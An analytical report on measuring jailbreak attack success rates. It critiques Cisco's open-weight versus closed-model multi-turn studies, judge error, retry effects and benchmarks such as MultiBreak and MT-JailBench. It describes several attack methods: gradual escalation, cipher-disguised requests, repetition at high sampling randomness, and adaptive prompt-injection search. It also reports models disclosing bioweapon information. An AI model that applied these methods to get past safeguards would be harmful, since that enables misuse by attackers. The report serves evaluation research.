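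GPT-5.4's ninefold rise is also larger than that of any open-weight model, the highest being Phi-4's at 8.5-fold. Ratios this large are therefore not limited to open-weight models. The comparison does not establish that GPT-5.4's ratio is really higher than Phi-4's, because GPT-5.4's single-turn rate comes from 55 successes, and ten more would have lowered its ratio to 7.6.

The closed average depends heavily on which models Cisco chose. Five of the 15 are Claude models, with rates between 11% and 17%. If each developer counts equally, the closed average rises to about 39%. The open-weight average stays at 64% because each of those models came from a different developer. The difference therefore shrinks from 37 points to about 26.

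Single-turn attacks succeeded more often on average against the closed models than against the open-weight ones, the reverse of the multi-turn result. The results table above gives single-turn rates for ten of the closed models. Even if the other five all matched the lowest rate in the test, the closed average would be 17.5%, compared with 13.1% for the open-weight models. If the multi-turn averages measured the effect of openness, the single-turn averages would too, and they would show that closed models are weaker against single prompts. More likely, the prompts and the choice of models shaped both sets of averages. The three Nova models account for much of the high closed figure, and Cisco had selected some of the 2026 prompts because they had succeeded.

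Two developers, OpenAI and Google, had models in both tests. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20b, had a higher multi-turn rate (39.66%) than its four closed models (about 12% to 25%), but Google's open-weight Gemma had a lower rate (25.86%) than its closed Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%). Each developer's models also differ in size and age, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of openness any better than the averages do.

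Google's results also count against the explanation based on developers' priorities. Chang and colleagues had attributed Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap of all the closed models.

The different units of success could greatly change the reported rates. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeds, the success rate is 20% when counted by attack but 100% when counted by conversation.

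A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16% of the time. If the 4.8 attacks in a conversation were independent, all of them would fail in about 57% of conversations ((1 − 0.1116)^4.8), and at least one would succeed in the other 43%. The same calculation for all 15 entries gives an average of about 65%, almost exactly the open-weight average.

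That is an extreme case, because attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. What the team called a conversation in 2025 may even be what it called an attack in 2026, in which case the rates need no conversion. The 2025 design of 96 intents and five strategies would produce 480 attempts per model, close to the 466 attacks per model in 2026. Depending on how the team counted, the change of unit could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of the gap between the averages.

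The attackers and judges may have differed as well. Cisco states that all 15 closed entries faced the same testing system and prompt banks, but it does not say the same of the open-weight models. If the team replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a stricter judge by 2026, attack success rates would have fallen even if the models were no safer.

The closed models are also newer on the whole, so their developers had more time to respond to published multi-turn attacks before release. Mistral Large-2 dates from July 2024, according to its version number, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Settings are another possible cause of the gap. Some of the open-weight models, such as Qwen3-32B, also have a reasoning mode, and Chang and colleagues do not report whether it was on. For Grok, that setting alone made a larger difference than the 37 points between the two averages.

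Some of the gap may still be real, since two thirds of the closed entries had lower rates than any open-weight model. Publishing a model's weights does not change how it answers a prompt, so if closed models do resist multi-turn attacks better, the cause must be something that tends to accompany closed release, such as more safety training, greater size or hidden filters. The two Cisco studies cannot separate these possible causes.

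### Cisco's claim that the weakness is common to both kinds

In its announcement of the closed-model results, Cisco concluded that "multi-turn vulnerability is a structural property of the current frontier", whether or not a developer publishes the weights. Cisco did not present the two studies as evidence that closed models are safer.

The evidence supports part of this claim. In both studies, most multi-turn attacks succeeded against some models. The high attack success rates for Grok and Gemini are enough to show that keeping the weights private does not by itself make a model resistant, whether or not the studies used matching tests.

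The word "structural" is harder to defend because it suggests that the weakness comes from something all these models share. No model resisted every attack, but the closed models' rates ranged from 8% to 88%, and one setting halved Grok's rate. Such large differences suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal.

Newer closed models still differ in this way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four models under identical conditions. The testers tried to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks and recorded what this would cost an attacker. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The developers split the same way in Cisco's test, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had much lower multi-turn attack success rates than Google's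 and xAI's.

Cisco uses its claim to argue for protections outside the model, such as filters and monitoring. Chang told Help Net Security that these reduce the risk without eliminating it. Cisco sells such protections. It also has a business connection with Anthropic, one of the developers it tested, because the attack-testing service that Chang and Varakantam announced is to use an Anthropic model. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the May results, but it is relevant when comparing Anthropic's rates with its competitors'.

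### The biological-weapon findings of July 2026

Two months after the closed-model study, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) combined this report with success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models from five developers.

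Those rates almost certainly come from the May study, because the number of models, the number of developers and both ends of the range match. So they describe attacks on many subjects, from hate speech to murder, not just questions about biological weapons.

The design of the May study also means that the 8% and 88% figures can't be read as biological rates. In most harm categories, Conley and Chang made only five attacks on each model, which can produce rates of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, but not 8% or 88%. The 88% was also the rate for Grok without reasoning, which was not among the three chatbots in the Journal's story. The highest multi-turn rate for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was 73.35%, for Gemini 3 Pro.

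The conversations about biological weapons may have been a separate exercise. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* describes attacks on chatbots, whereas the May study tested models without a finished product's safeguards. The article gives no success rate, and Constantin gives no separate rate for biological questions. If Cisco did run new tests, the coverage shows only that its researchers got past the safeguards of three closed chatbots. Neither article describes a similar attempt on an open-weight model.

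## When two attack success rates can be compared

The two Cisco studies differ in their prompts, their units of success and perhaps their judges. Chouldechova and colleagues, six researchers at Microsoft, set out conditions for determining which differences of this kind invalidate a comparison. They argue that many published claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, lack support because the attack success rates behind them measure different things or measure the right thing badly.

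### What an attack success rate estimates

They start with a clinical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of the patients on the new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of the others. These figures describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new treatment better extends the result to other patients and assumes that "better" means higher three-year survival, leaving aside side effects and cost. Similarly, calling a model safer because fewer attacks on it succeeded extends the result beyond the attacks tested and assumes that "safer" means a lower attack success rate.

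The survival rate that matters belongs to a whole population of patients, and the trial only estimates it. For jailbreaks the population consists of attacks, so testers have to specify which attacks they mean. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model, (*s*, 𝒟, 𝒞). It has three parts:

- *s*, the success criteria. For a harmful request *P* and a response *R*, *s*(*R*; *P*) is 1 if the response counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. It works like the verdict of an expert who applies the rules without ever making a mistake.
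- 𝒟, the distribution of harmful goals, meaning which requests attackers make and how often they make each one.
- 𝒞, the conditions of attack, including the attacker's method, access, information and resources. For a conversation, these include the number of turns and restarts.

Together they fix the true attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one response to each request,

α = Pr[*s*(*R*; *P*) = 1], where *P* comes from 𝒟 and the attack takes place under 𝒞.

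Testers cannot observe α. They have a list of *n* requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge *J* in place of *s*, and they calculate

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*R*ᵢ; *P*ᵢ).

Comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence requires that the two true probabilities of success are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR is a good estimate of its own true probability. A margin of error cannot establish either condition, because it describes only the random variation from sampling attacks.

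*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises this diagnosis for not quantifying how far the evidence falls short. Chance can strongly affect a measured success rate when successes are rare. If 100 independent attacks on a model all fail, the true success rate could still be 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about one time in 20.

### Conceptual coherence

Two attack success rates aren't comparable if one attack gets more tries per request than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-cited jailbreak study, which reported success on 89% of requests for its own method and 31% for a rival, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. The study generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and counted the request as a success if the highest-scoring answer passed the judge. It generated one answer per request with the rival method. With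 392 independent tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

The 392 answers came from 49 different decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The study's authors had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues took the same 100 harmful requests and generated 49 answers to each one under every setting. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20% for the 13B model, except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. (In the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate rose more noticeably too.)

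The average success rate per try can stay the same while the success rate over 49 tries rises, if the successes are spread more evenly over the requests. If 20 requests out of 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% with either one try or 49. If every request works 20% of the time, the rate is still 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49. The experiment found a milder version of this. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more, which made those requests more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

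Two models with equal single-try rates can therefore differ greatly against a persistent attacker. Simply repeating a request is also a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods reported an 88% success rate for the best method against this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

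Changing how many answers each attack can generate can reverse their ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that rewrites the request and another that wraps it in a fictional scene. Against Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model, the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could generate up to 25 answers and the fictional-scene attack only one. When each could generate five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower.

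The ASR also depends on how many times an attack must work to count as a success. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), raising the requirement from one success to ten can sharply lower the ASR of the same attack. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

Cisco's apparent switch from counting conversations to counting attacks raises the same problem.

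Comparisons between kinds of harm can also mislead because the requests may differ in difficulty. If a test paired easy requests for adult content with very hard requests for hate speech, the model would look weaker on adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when the requests in both categories reflect what real users ask. The result then describes how often the model produces harmful content in use, but not whether it is inherently weaker against one kind of harm.

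### Measurement validity

Even when two true probabilities are worth comparing, the measured rates can be wrong, for example because the requests are not really harmful. The 160 requests in the repetition test came from the evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods and were all meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. A model that answers harmless requests gets a higher ASR without doing anything wrong.

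A comparison can be unfair even when both models take the same test. If a developer has trained one model on the test's prompts, its result no longer shows how it handles new prompts. Sometimes a fair comparison requires different tests. To measure toxic speech in both English and French, for example, researchers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and judges for each language.

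### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm over a harmless answer. Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

observed rate = *t* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

A measured attack success rate includes both the real successes that the judge catches and its false alarms, which are failed attacks it marks as successes. If the true rate is 20% and the judge catches 90% of successes, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a measured rate of 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 22%. A false-alarm rate of 15% gives 30%. Two equally safe models would therefore appear eight points apart if the judge's false-alarm rate were 5% on one model's answers and 15% on the other's.

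Two models with the same true attack success rate can get different observed rates, even when the same judge scores both with equal overall accuracy. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

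False alarms also distort the ratio between multi-turn and single-turn rates. Suppose the true rates are 2% for single prompts and 20% for conversations, a tenfold difference. If the judge detects 90% of successful attacks (*t*) and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones (*f*) in both settings, the observed rates are 6.7% and 22%, a 3.3-fold difference. Most of the 6.7% consists of false alarms. If the judge makes more false alarms in conversations than on single prompts, it can exaggerate the ratio instead.

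Judging every answer in a conversation adds to the problem when one positive verdict is enough to count the attack as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it would count about 40% of harmless ten-answer conversations as successful attacks.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

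With *t* = 90%, an observed attack success rate of 30% corrects to 20% if the false-alarm rate is 15%, but to about 29% if it is 5%. To make the correction, researchers need people to check a sample of verdicts for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

### How well judges agree with people

Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are refusals, because a judge that always answered "no success" would usually be right. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

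Judges are most reliable when success is a definite event. *ASPI* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and counted an attack as successful if the agent fully complied with it. Agreement between the judge and people, measured by kappa, was 0.905. Three people who labelled the cases agreed less with one another, scoring 0.775 on a related measure.

Judging whether text is harmful takes more interpretation. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a general-purpose judge missed 6% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on 16% of harmless ones, so the false-alarm rates in the worked example above are realistic. With these error rates, a true attack success rate of 20% would be measured as about 32%.

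Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same answers from two Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the answers, and the judges' agreement with those labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. The researcher found successes in 4.2% of the older model's answers and 5.0% of the newer one's, a difference that chance could easily explain. One judge put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two judges ranked the models in opposite order. The second judge had counted many refusals as successes, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

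Some of these disagreements are about what success means. If a weak model writes malicious code that doesn't run, a judge looking for compliance will count the attack as a success, but one looking for usable help will not. Neither judge is wrong until the researchers have defined success, *s*. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

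Some answers counted as successes are useless by any definition. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the answers as successes. A second judge, a language model instructed to consider how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 2.7%. In a sample of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 translated the request back into English, so the first judge was counting misunderstood tasks as failures of safety training.

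*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human verdicts on answers from four open-weight models and found that four automated judges did little better than guessing. The smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals, so the result describes accuracy on hard cases rather than average accuracy. It still matters for attack success rates, because they are calculated by counting flagged answers. In one example, an attack that samples a very large number of answers had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

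Small judges can also miss harmful answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, eight judges labelled the same 900 answers from a small Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 1.0% of them as complying with the harmful request, and GPT-OSS-20b labelled 24.8% that way. On 900 answers from a Gemma model, the Llama judge found no compliance, yet it agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the answers because most of them were refusals. The small judges tended to label harmful answers as evasive, especially when the harmful content was in a story. Role-play, one of Cisco's five strategies, could produce many such answers.

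The error can also differ between open-weight and closed models. *MultiBreak* sent the same multi-turn attacks to three open-weight and two closed models and used two judges. Averaging its first-attempt rates gives:

| Judge | Three open-weight models | Two closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 77.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9% | 75.0% |

The open-weight models look slightly weaker than the closed ones with Llama Guard as the judge, but much stronger with GPT-4o-mini. In the human check, a GPT judge agreed with people on 89% and 91% of the closed models' answers, but on only 13%, 14% and 46% of the open-weight models' answers. On the DeepSeek model, it never counted a failed attack as a success, so every disagreement was a successful attack it missed. The agreement figures need some caution because the judge named in the check is GPT-4.1-mini, not GPT-4o-mini.

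Llama Guard's false-alarm rate in the same check ranged from 0% to 60% across models, but the rates did not divide neatly between open-weight and closed models. The rate was 60% for the DeepSeek model and 2.4% for Llama 3.1-8B, both open-weight.

There is less evidence on judges' accuracy in long conversations. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled 279 attack conversations and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. *ATTCK-R* then scored three judges with F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect judge. GPT-OSS-20b scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judge in Cisco's 2025 conversations, is older than all three.

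A newer model did well as a judge on an easier task. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts matched manual verdicts on 269 of 300 everyday multi-turn interactions (89.7%). The manual checkers inspected the disagreements case by case, so the model's verdicts may have influenced theirs.

Judging late turns is a separate problem, and there is hardly any evidence on it. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three judges scored every round of 15 conversations, but three of the four successful attacks came in the first round. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested conversations of up to 101 turns and found that only 15% to 44% of the final answers were safe. Llama Guard was the only judge, and they left human review to future work. If Llama Guard wrongly flags more answers as unsafe when conversations get longer and stranger,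 some of the measured decline in safety is not real.

### A study that would isolate openness

The cleanest way to study openness would be to test the same model with and without published weights. Given the same settings and safeguards, the true success rates must be equal for an attacker who can only send text, because publishing the weights does not change the model's answers. Any difference beyond chance would mean the test was faulty.

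Publication can still matter indirectly. An attacker with a private copy can practise on it for as long as he likes without any risk of a ban, then use what worked against the hosted version. An operator can keep filters on a closed service but not on private copies. And a developer who plans to publish a model may train it differently from the start. Each possibility calls for its own comparison:

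| What differs | What stays the same | What the gap in ASR measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attacker can practise on a private copy | Model, safeguards, attempts on the hosted version | The help that a copy gives to attackers |
| Whether filters are on | Model, attacker, budget | The protection that filters add |
| Whether the developer published the model | Size, age, capability, settings, safeguards | How models that developers publish differ from those they keep closed |

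All three comparisons need the same attacker model, harmful goals, number of turns, number of retries and rule for counting success. The prompts should be new and private, so that no developer can have trained on them. People should check the judge's verdicts separately for each model, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 harmless answers per model.

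The third comparison is the hardest, because no two models match perfectly. In a drug trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but developers don't choose at random which models to publish. Researchers would have to find many similar pairs, ideally each with an open-weight and a closed model from the same company. Ten thousand attacks on one pair can measure the difference between those two models very precisely, but the pair is still a single observation about openness. If openness made no difference, five pairs would still all differ in the same direction about 6% of the time.

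For a fair test, researchers would also need the developers of closed models to permit attacks, provide a fixed version of the model and give researchers control over its filters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left closed models out, partly because harmful test queries frequently led to account suspensions and partly because developers often change or withdraw models without notice.

### When an imperfect comparison is good enough

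A hospital choosing between two chatbots, perhaps an open-weight model on its own servers and a closed service, might say it only needs to know which one is harder to misuse. It might consider it irrelevant whether the difference comes from openness, size or better filters, because it will get the whole product either way.

This is a good argument if the test resembles the hospital's situation. The test should use the exact versions, settings and filters the hospital would install, and the kinds of requests and amount of persistence it expects. Even then, a closed service may change after the test.

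The difference must also be too large for judge errors to explain. If two products have the same true rate *p*, the formula for judge error gives

observed gap = (*t*₁ − *t*₂) · *p* + (*f*₁ − *f*₂) · (1 − *p*),

where the subscripts refer to the two products. This is a weighted average of the two differences, so it can't be larger than the bigger of them. If the hospital measures 10% for one product and 40% for the other, judge errors could account for the whole gap only if the judge's catch rate or false-alarm rate differed by at least 30 points between the products. Differences that large do occur, as *MultiBreak* found, but a manual check of a hundred or so successes and as many failures from each product would probably expose them. A gap of five points would need a much larger check.

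The hospital could not tell from its result whether open-weight models in general are easier to attack, and the result would be of limited use to a government deciding whether developers should publish weights. Patients and staff can only send text to the hospital's chatbot. People who download a model can also retrain it or remove its filters, so attacks on it happen under different conditions, with a different α.

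## Experiments on what the extra turns contribute

Multi-turn attackers get more tries and more feedback than a single prompt allows, but an attacker who sends separate prompts in new chats can get both too. To learn what the conversation itself contributes, researchers have to give both kinds of attacker the same number of tries, the same feedback and equally good prompts, which few experiments come close to doing.

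### Human attackers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early study from the company Scale AI, compared multi-turn attacks by humans with six automated single-turn attacks. Experienced testers, working through a chat window, tried to get four versions of Llama 3 8B, each hardened by a different defence, to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection.

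| Defence | Human attackers | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% (from its developers' own paper) |

Only some of the results match the contrast the study became known for, between human success above 70% and single-digit rates for automated attacks. The results for LAT do, since no single automated attack succeeded more than 5.8% of the time. Against DERTA, however, individual automated attacks succeeded 16% to 35% of the time, and the human rate against RR was well below 70%. The two CYGNET figures come from different tests, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing them directly.

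The study changed the attacker as well as the number of turns. Up to three people attempted each request, with 30 minutes each, and they could read every answer before writing their next message. The automated attacks ran for a set number of steps, which can't easily be converted into minutes of human work. About one in twelve of the successful human attacks needed only one turn, so some of the human advantage did not come from extra turns. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison. They suggest limiting human attackers to a single turn in future work, which would show how much of the gap comes from using human attackers.

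An automated attack can also produce a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* tested a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with circuit breakers, the method behind both RR and CYGNET. Automated gradual escalation succeeded 54.2% of the time, whereas an earlier paper had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks on models with this defence. But the program could use up to ten turns and go back and try again up to ten times, so it too had many more chances than a single prompt.

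### The retry calculation

A simple calculation shows how much extra chances could matter. Suppose each try succeeds 13% of the time, about the same as Cisco's single-turn average, and the tries are independent. The probability that at least one of seven tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁷ = 1 − 0.87⁷ ≈ 62%.

Cisco's multi-turn average was 64%, and its conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. Seven chances could therefore, in principle, produce almost the whole rise even if the conversation itself did not help the attacker.

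Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time on half the requests and 25% of the time on the other half, which still averages 13%. After seven tries, the attacker has succeeded at least once on about 7% of the hard requests and 87% of the easy ones, or 47% overall. Any such variation between requests lowers the result below 62%.

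*MultiBreak* measured the effect of repetition by sending the English conversations from *SafeDialBench* (2025), an earlier collection of multi-turn attacks, to Llama 3.1-8B up to ten times each. The last column below gives the figures expected if the tries were independent.

| Tries per conversation | Succeeded at least once | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 47% |
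| 10 | 35.3% | 72% |

Repeating the attack tripled the success rate, although the attacker's messages and the number of turns stayed the same. The judge, Llama Guard, rarely raised false alarms on this model in the human check, so false alarms probably explain little of the rise. The same table in *MultiBreak* contains ten combinations of model, judge and test set with a first-try success rate between 10% and 20%. After ten tries, the rates were 2.1 to 4.5 times as high, but all were lower than they would have been if the tries were independent.

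The turns of one conversation differ from separate tries in other ways. In gradual escalation, the early turns don't ask for anything harmful, so a seven-turn conversation may contain only one or two real tries. A refusal also stays in the conversation history and can make the next refusal more likely. One of Scale AI's testers wrote that the LAT model could not recover once it had noticed an attempt to get harmful answers, while another found that DERTA could be persuaded to answer after refusing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may improve his chances with every turn. So the calculation shows that retries could account for a large rise, but it can't show how much of Cisco's rise came from them.

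### The same request, whole or in pieces

The most direct way to isolate the effect of the extra turns is to send the same text both as a single prompt and over several turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* did this with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using harmful requests disguised with a simple cipher. The researchers wrote every turn in advance, so the multi-turn version gave the attacker no feedback and no extra tries. They labelled the answers by hand, which avoids most of the problems with automated judges.

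On average, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. The ratio was about 1.15, compared with 4.9 in Cisco's test of open-weight models. The researchers labelled only 382 cases, so chance might explain the three-point gap. When they counted only attacks that the model had understood, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%.

The average is small, but the differences between models are larger. The 50% figure from this study, for Claude 3 Opus, is the share of successful attacks that worked in only one of the two formats. Of the successful attacks on this model, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts, so conversations succeeded about 1.6 times as often as single prompts. These percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, including five that worked only as conversations and one that worked only as a single prompt. With GPT-3.5,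 a third of the successful attacks worked only as single prompts and none worked only as conversations. GPT-3.5 also had trouble understanding the coded requests in either format.

Splitting a request can therefore help an attacker, but in this test it helped much less than Cisco's ratio might suggest. The result may not apply to other strategies. Gradual escalation depends on the model's answers and has no natural single-prompt version, so this method cannot test it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

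The opposite experiment condenses a conversation into one prompt. *M2S* (2025) reports that such prompts can be as effective as a conversation while requiring as little effort as a single message.

### Single prompts and conversations with the same goals

*MultiBreak* compared multi-turn conversations with single prompts on a larger scale. The collection has 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The researchers generated single prompts for the same goals and tried each attack once. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns.

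This improves on Cisco's test, which used different goals for its single prompts and its conversations. The scripts also do not react to the model's answers, so feedback during the attack cannot affect the results. But the researchers trained their conversation-writing models on attacks that had worked, ran the new conversations against several target models, and kept those that succeeded often enough. A separate program wrote the single prompts, and the researchers do not describe a similar selection for them, so the comparison may favor the conversations.

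Another problem is that the reported increase of up to 44.8% comes from the categories in which single prompts had done worst. Some of these categories will have had low success rates partly by chance, and their rates would probably have been higher in a second test, even with new single prompts.

How much selection and better writing can matter is clear from tests in which every attack is a conversation. These are the success rates of five collections against Llama 3.1-8B, with one try each and Llama Guard as the judge:

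| Collection | ASR |
|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3% |
| RedQueen | 7.0% |
| SafeDialBench | 11.8% |
| Scale AI's human conversations | 48.8% |
| MultiBreak | 68.2% |

The two most successful collections contain only conversations that had already worked against some model. *MultiBreak* began with a pool of existing attacks that succeeded 10.77% of the time against this model, before the rounds of training and selection. The collections cover different goals, so prompt quality may not explain the whole range. Still, the gap between weak and strong conversations is larger than the 51-point average gap between single prompts and conversations in Cisco's 2025 test, so a comparison of formats can easily end up measuring differences in prompt quality.

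### When in a conversation attacks succeed

If a conversation gradually weakens a model's resistance, attacks should succeed more often in later turns. *SafeDialBench* reports this pattern, with safety scores that stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. It concludes that the harmless turns shift the model little by little until it crosses a threshold.

Many multi-turn attacks put the harmful request at the end, so a simpler explanation may be that the model has little to get wrong in the first three turns. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the final request with the earlier turns, without them, and after an equally long conversation about something unrelated.

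Most successes in *ADVERSA* came in the first round, but it has one clear example of a conversation that made a difference. GPT-5.2 firmly refused a request in round one, and the attacker model reframed it and succeeded in round two. The attacker had read the refusal before rewriting the request, so the success may be due to that feedback rather than to anything that had built up in the conversation. Trying the reframed request in a new chat would have helped distinguish these explanations.

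The same study shows how the attacker model can distort a result. In the conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker model refused on three turns to write an attack. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models, and its measured resistance was partly due to these refusals.

### Adaptive attacks without a conversation

Chang and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the method to the defence. That paper's experiments concern adaptive attacks in general and do not compare conversations with single prompts.

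Ten of the 12 defences the researchers broke are meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page. The victim is usually the user, who hasn't asked for anything harmful.

In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an input, scores the system's response, and uses the most promising attempts to write new ones. Each new attempt is a revised input rather than the next message in a chat. In one version, the program had 160 attempts for each target, in 32 sessions of five, and its weights changed as it learned which attempts worked.

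Feedback and persistence made an enormous difference. Two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones succeeded. For a defence built into the model by training, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so a lenient judge does not explain the increase. They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who together defeated every defence they faced. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. (The collective figure benefits from the number of people, since one success by anyone was enough.)

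One of the two jailbreak defences was circuit breakers, so three kinds of attack on the same method can be set side by side:

| Attack on circuit breakers | ASR |
|---|---|
| Single-turn attacks, average | 3.8% |
| Automated gradual escalation, up to ten turns | 54.2% |
| Revised single inputs, up to 160 attempts | 100% |

The tests used different requests and judges, and the last attacker had by far the largest budget, so the table can't rank conversations against revised single inputs. But it does show that a defence can look strong against ordinary single-turn attacks and still fail completely against revised single inputs. Multi-turn tests may partly reveal that the single-turn attacks were weak.

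### Five multi-turn attacks on equal terms

With MT-JailBench (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues examined how much reported success depends on the attacker's budget and the judge. They ran five published multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each attack first ran largely as designed, with up to 50 exchanges per request. They then limited each attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

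They also varied the judge. Each attack came with its own judge, but in the stricter condition an attack counted as successful only if three different judges agreed that it was. The table gives averages over the four target models, calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
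| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| XTeaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first, and Chain of Attack from first to third. The smaller budget alone lowered the success rates of three attacks by 20 to 29 points but did not lower Crescendo's. The three attacks lost points because they rely on starting again or changing direction when a conversation goes badly, so their original rates partly measured how long the attacker was allowed to search.

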